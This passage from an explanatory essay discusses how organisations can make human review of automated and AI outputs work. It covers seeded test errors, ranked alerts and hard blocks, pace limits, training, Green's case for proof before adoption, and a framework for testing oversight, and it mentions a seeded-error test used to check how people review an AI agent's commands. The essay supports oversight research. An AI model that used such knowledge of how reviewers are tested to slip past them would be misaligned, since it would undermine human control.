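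Seeded errors may also keep people alert. Maguire and Dunn, who planned an early American evaluation of the technology, proposed testing whether it improved and maintained detection. Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect an improvement. Suppose a reviewer has d′ = 2, a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and 0.1 per cent of outputs are wrong. Her best criterion is so strict that she catches fewer than 1 per cent of errors. If her employer plants enough errors to raise the rate to 3 per cent, and treats missing a planted error as seriously as missing a real one, her best criterion becomes less strict. She then catches about 23 per cent of errors, including the real ones if they look like the planted ones, and wrongly stops about 0.3 per cent of correct outputs.

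In a 2007 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback. Buser and colleagues describe countering the effect of rarity as one purpose of threat image projection, but their study had no comparison group of screeners who worked without it. The field evidence therefore supports seeding as a way to measure performance, but only the laboratory evidence supports it as a way to improve performance.

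Anthropic's dangerous-command test used a seeded error to measure review of an AI agent. An employer could make such a test routine:

1. Someone writes wrong outputs that resemble the system's real mistakes, including subtle ones.
2. The software mixes a few into each reviewer's normal queue and makes sure that none can take effect, even if she approves it.
3. The reviewer learns immediately whether she caught or missed the error.
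4. Someone also rechecks a random sample of the real outputs she rejected, since a hit rate alone would reward her for rejecting everything.

The main drawbacks of planting errors are the staff time it takes and the danger that a planted error is not removed in time, so that a fictitious payment reaches the bank or a false diagnosis enters a patient's record. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. Even a well-run program measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, which would probably not have included the amount field with 15 zeros at Citigroup.

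### Alerts, workload and hard blocks

The hospital records suggest that clinicians ignore useful warnings partly because they see so many useless ones. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that warned about the same drug interactions. One ranked its warnings by severity and the other displayed them all the same way. Clinicians accepted 29 per cent of the warnings at the first hospital and 10 per cent at the second. For the most dangerous interactions, they accepted 100 per cent at the first hospital, where they could not override those warnings, and 34 per cent at the second. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways. Ranking might have helped the trader at Citigroup, whose most important warning was at the bottom of a list of 711.

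A hard block works without the user's vigilance, but it can also stop correct actions. Brian Strom and colleagues tested an almost complete block in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, published in 2010. The block applied to orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect. Clinicians abandoned the order after 57 per cent of alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent in the group without the block. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

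Hard blocks are therefore best suited to cases where nearly every action beyond the limit is wrong, or where a delay does little harm. A $444 billion share order meets both conditions, while many prescriptions meet neither. Hard blocks also stop only errors that a computer can recognise from a rule. A person still has to notice when a loan proposal is within every limit but rests on a misunderstanding of the applicant's business.

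Employers can limit how long or how fast people review. EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time before a break or another task. Buser (2023) tested whether this limit helps, in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. In a laboratory experiment, screeners who worked for an hour without a break did as well as those who took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones did not decline, although they changed how much evidence they required before calling a bag dangerous.

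In a four-month field study at a European airport, screeners worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint for up to an hour at a time. Their detection of projected threats fell over time only when they had to inspect many images per minute. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes an earlier study at checkpoints in which detection fell after ten minutes under a high workload. Both studies suggest that limiting pace matters at least as much as limiting time. Buser concludes that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

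That advice needs some care, because the field study did not randomly assign busy and quiet periods. If tired screeners stopped sooner, the results from late in the hour came from the more alert ones. Screening also differs from office review, since each bag takes seconds and screeners rotate between jobs. For loans or medical images, an employer would have to measure how fast its own reviewers can work before they start to miss errors. A slower pace costs money, and an employer that bought the system to save staff time may be reluctant to pay for it.

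### Training

Courses about automation bias have had limited effects, possibly because people can know that machines make mistakes and still be unable to tell which answers are wrong. The training did not help students in Skitka's study notice events that an automated aid missed. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, wrong recommendations lowered physicians' scores even though they had been trained in AI.

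Letting people experience failures during training is more promising. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Some saw the computer give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen the failures later checked more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis. They still checked less than they should have, and some participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

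This experiment was small and covered one aid, and it does not show how long the extra checking lasts once the failures stop. The airport system addresses that problem by giving screeners continual practice with feedback, though Buser and colleagues did not test how much of the screeners' skill came from it. Practice on the system's real past errors would also teach reviewers what those errors look like, which a general warning cannot do. Collecting such errors takes time, and the examples may go out of date when the developer changes the system.

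The table separates remedies that researchers have tested at work from those with only laboratory evidence, which here includes written cases and online tasks.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Field or laboratory | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Buçinca and colleagues, Everett and colleagues, the heart-sounds trial | Laboratory, mixed results | Time, and possibly more rejection of correct advice |
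| Accuracy cues | Qazi and colleagues (2026) | Laboratory | Other models may share the error |
| Explanations that speed up checking | Vasconcelos and colleagues | Laboratory | Bad explanations can persuade |
| Seeded errors to measure detection | Buser and colleagues | Field | Planted errors may take effect |
| Seeded errors to improve detection | Wolfe and colleagues | Laboratory | More false alarms |
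| Ranked alerts | Paterno and colleagues | Field, not randomised | People may neglect low-ranked alerts |
| Hard blocks | Strom and colleagues | Field, randomised | Blocks some correct actions |
| Limits on pace | Buser | Field, not randomised | More staff |
| Courses on automation bias | Skitka | Laboratory | Little help when the machine is silent |
| Practice with failures | Bahner and colleagues | Laboratory | Examples go out of date |

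### Green's case for proof before adoption

These remedies assume that an organisation should have human review and needs to improve it, which Green questions in the case of governments. He examined 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. None required an agency to test how well people work with an algorithm before adopting it. In his view, such policies give false assurance. A court or legislature that would otherwise reject a flawed algorithm accepts it because a person has the last word, and officials can blame that person when something goes wrong.

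Green's example of false assurance is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling on risk scores in sentencing. The court worried that the scores might be inaccurate but upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that it needs to be accurate if it does change sentences.

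He also criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping. Reviewers should usually agree with a good algorithm, and pressure to disagree will add mistakes. If they should often disagree with it, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is reliable and that the decision doesn't depend mainly on individual judgement, which a fixed rule can't supply. It would also need evidence that its staff can carry out the oversight it proposes. Green suggests running experiments first with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, then with the staff who will use the system, and continuing to monitor it after adoption. The public or an elected body would review the justification. Cambridge, Massachusetts,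 has a similar rule that lets city departments use surveillance technology only after the city council has approved a public report.

This would be much better than assuming that review works. But an experiment that gives reviewers many errors to find can make them look more reliable than they are, so an agency would also need to plant errors in the ordinary caseload later to check whether the result holds.

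Green also applies his burden of proof unevenly. When an algorithm is untrustworthy, or a decision needs a lot of discretion, he leaves the decision to people alone by default, even though they haven't had to pass a test either. Rejecting an algorithm could then preserve decisions that are worse or more biased than the algorithm's. Green rightly answers that an agency can still reform its decisions in other ways, but a fair comparison would test the existing process by the same standard as the proposed one.

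### Context, appeal and accountability

A defender of human review can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. A caseworker can learn that a family missed an appointment because of a funeral, which no database records. Someone who loses a benefit can bring new evidence to a person with the power to change the decision. An official who signs a decision can be required to explain it. Reviewers can do all of this even if they are not good at spotting wrong outputs in a long queue.

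This reply is strong for decisions that depend on circumstances the system cannot represent, and the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County are evidence that people use such information. Green doubts that people can use it reliably. He cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, often without realising it. A reviewer asked to add context may therefore consider less of it than she would have without the score.

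Appeals have a different weakness because they depend on people filing them. Green points out that many of those affected lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that the harm may already have happened by the time someone reviews the case. Patients and doctors appealed so few of the Medicare Advantage denials that even a perfect appeals process would have left most of the wrong ones in place.

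Holding people accountable is worthwhile only if they could have prevented the harm. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use or supply a system that was often wrong.

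The reply therefore supports keeping people involved, but often in a different job from approving every output. A welfare office could have staff interview claimants in difficult cases and hear appeals, with enough time and authority to change the result. The office would still need another way to catch routine errors, and it should not treat the availability of appeals as evidence that the original decisions are accurate.

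### Testing review like any other control

An organisation can test its reviewers by deliberately giving them errors to catch, once it has defined what they are supposed to achieve. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for this, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a signature on every decision is not evidence that oversight is effective.

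The framework describes three increasingly demanding forms of success, each of which suggests its own test:

- **Handover:** a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. An employer can switch the system off during a drill and see whether staff can do the work.
- **Error detection:** a person recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it. Seeded errors measure this.
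- **Synergy:** a person corrects wrong outputs and leaves good ones alone, ideally until the two together do better than either would alone. Measuring this requires the accuracy of the person, the system and the combination on the same cases.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight between people who see different things. In a hospital, a radiologist may correct one patient's report in real time, while a developer looks for a decline in the system's performance across thousands of patients. A compliance officer can require retraining. This division is suited to catching faults like the one in the heart-sounds trial, which are easier to see across many patients than in a single case.

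Under the framework, oversight should reduce risk "sufficiently", so an employer or regulator still has to decide how much is enough. Suppose a lender's system is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The lender plants 100 wrong proposals, and its reviewers catch 70. It also has senior staff recheck a sample of real decisions and finds that reviewers reject 2 per cent of correct proposals. Leaving aside wages, the inequality for when review reduces expected cost implies that review is worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than about 2.8 times as much as a wrong rejection. With only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61 to 79 per cent, but that moves the threshold only between 2.5 and 3.2. If a bad loan costs the lender ten times as much as a lost customer, 100 planted errors are enough to show that review is worthwhile. The lender would have to keep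 planting errors, because reviewers may catch fewer once they know the test is over.
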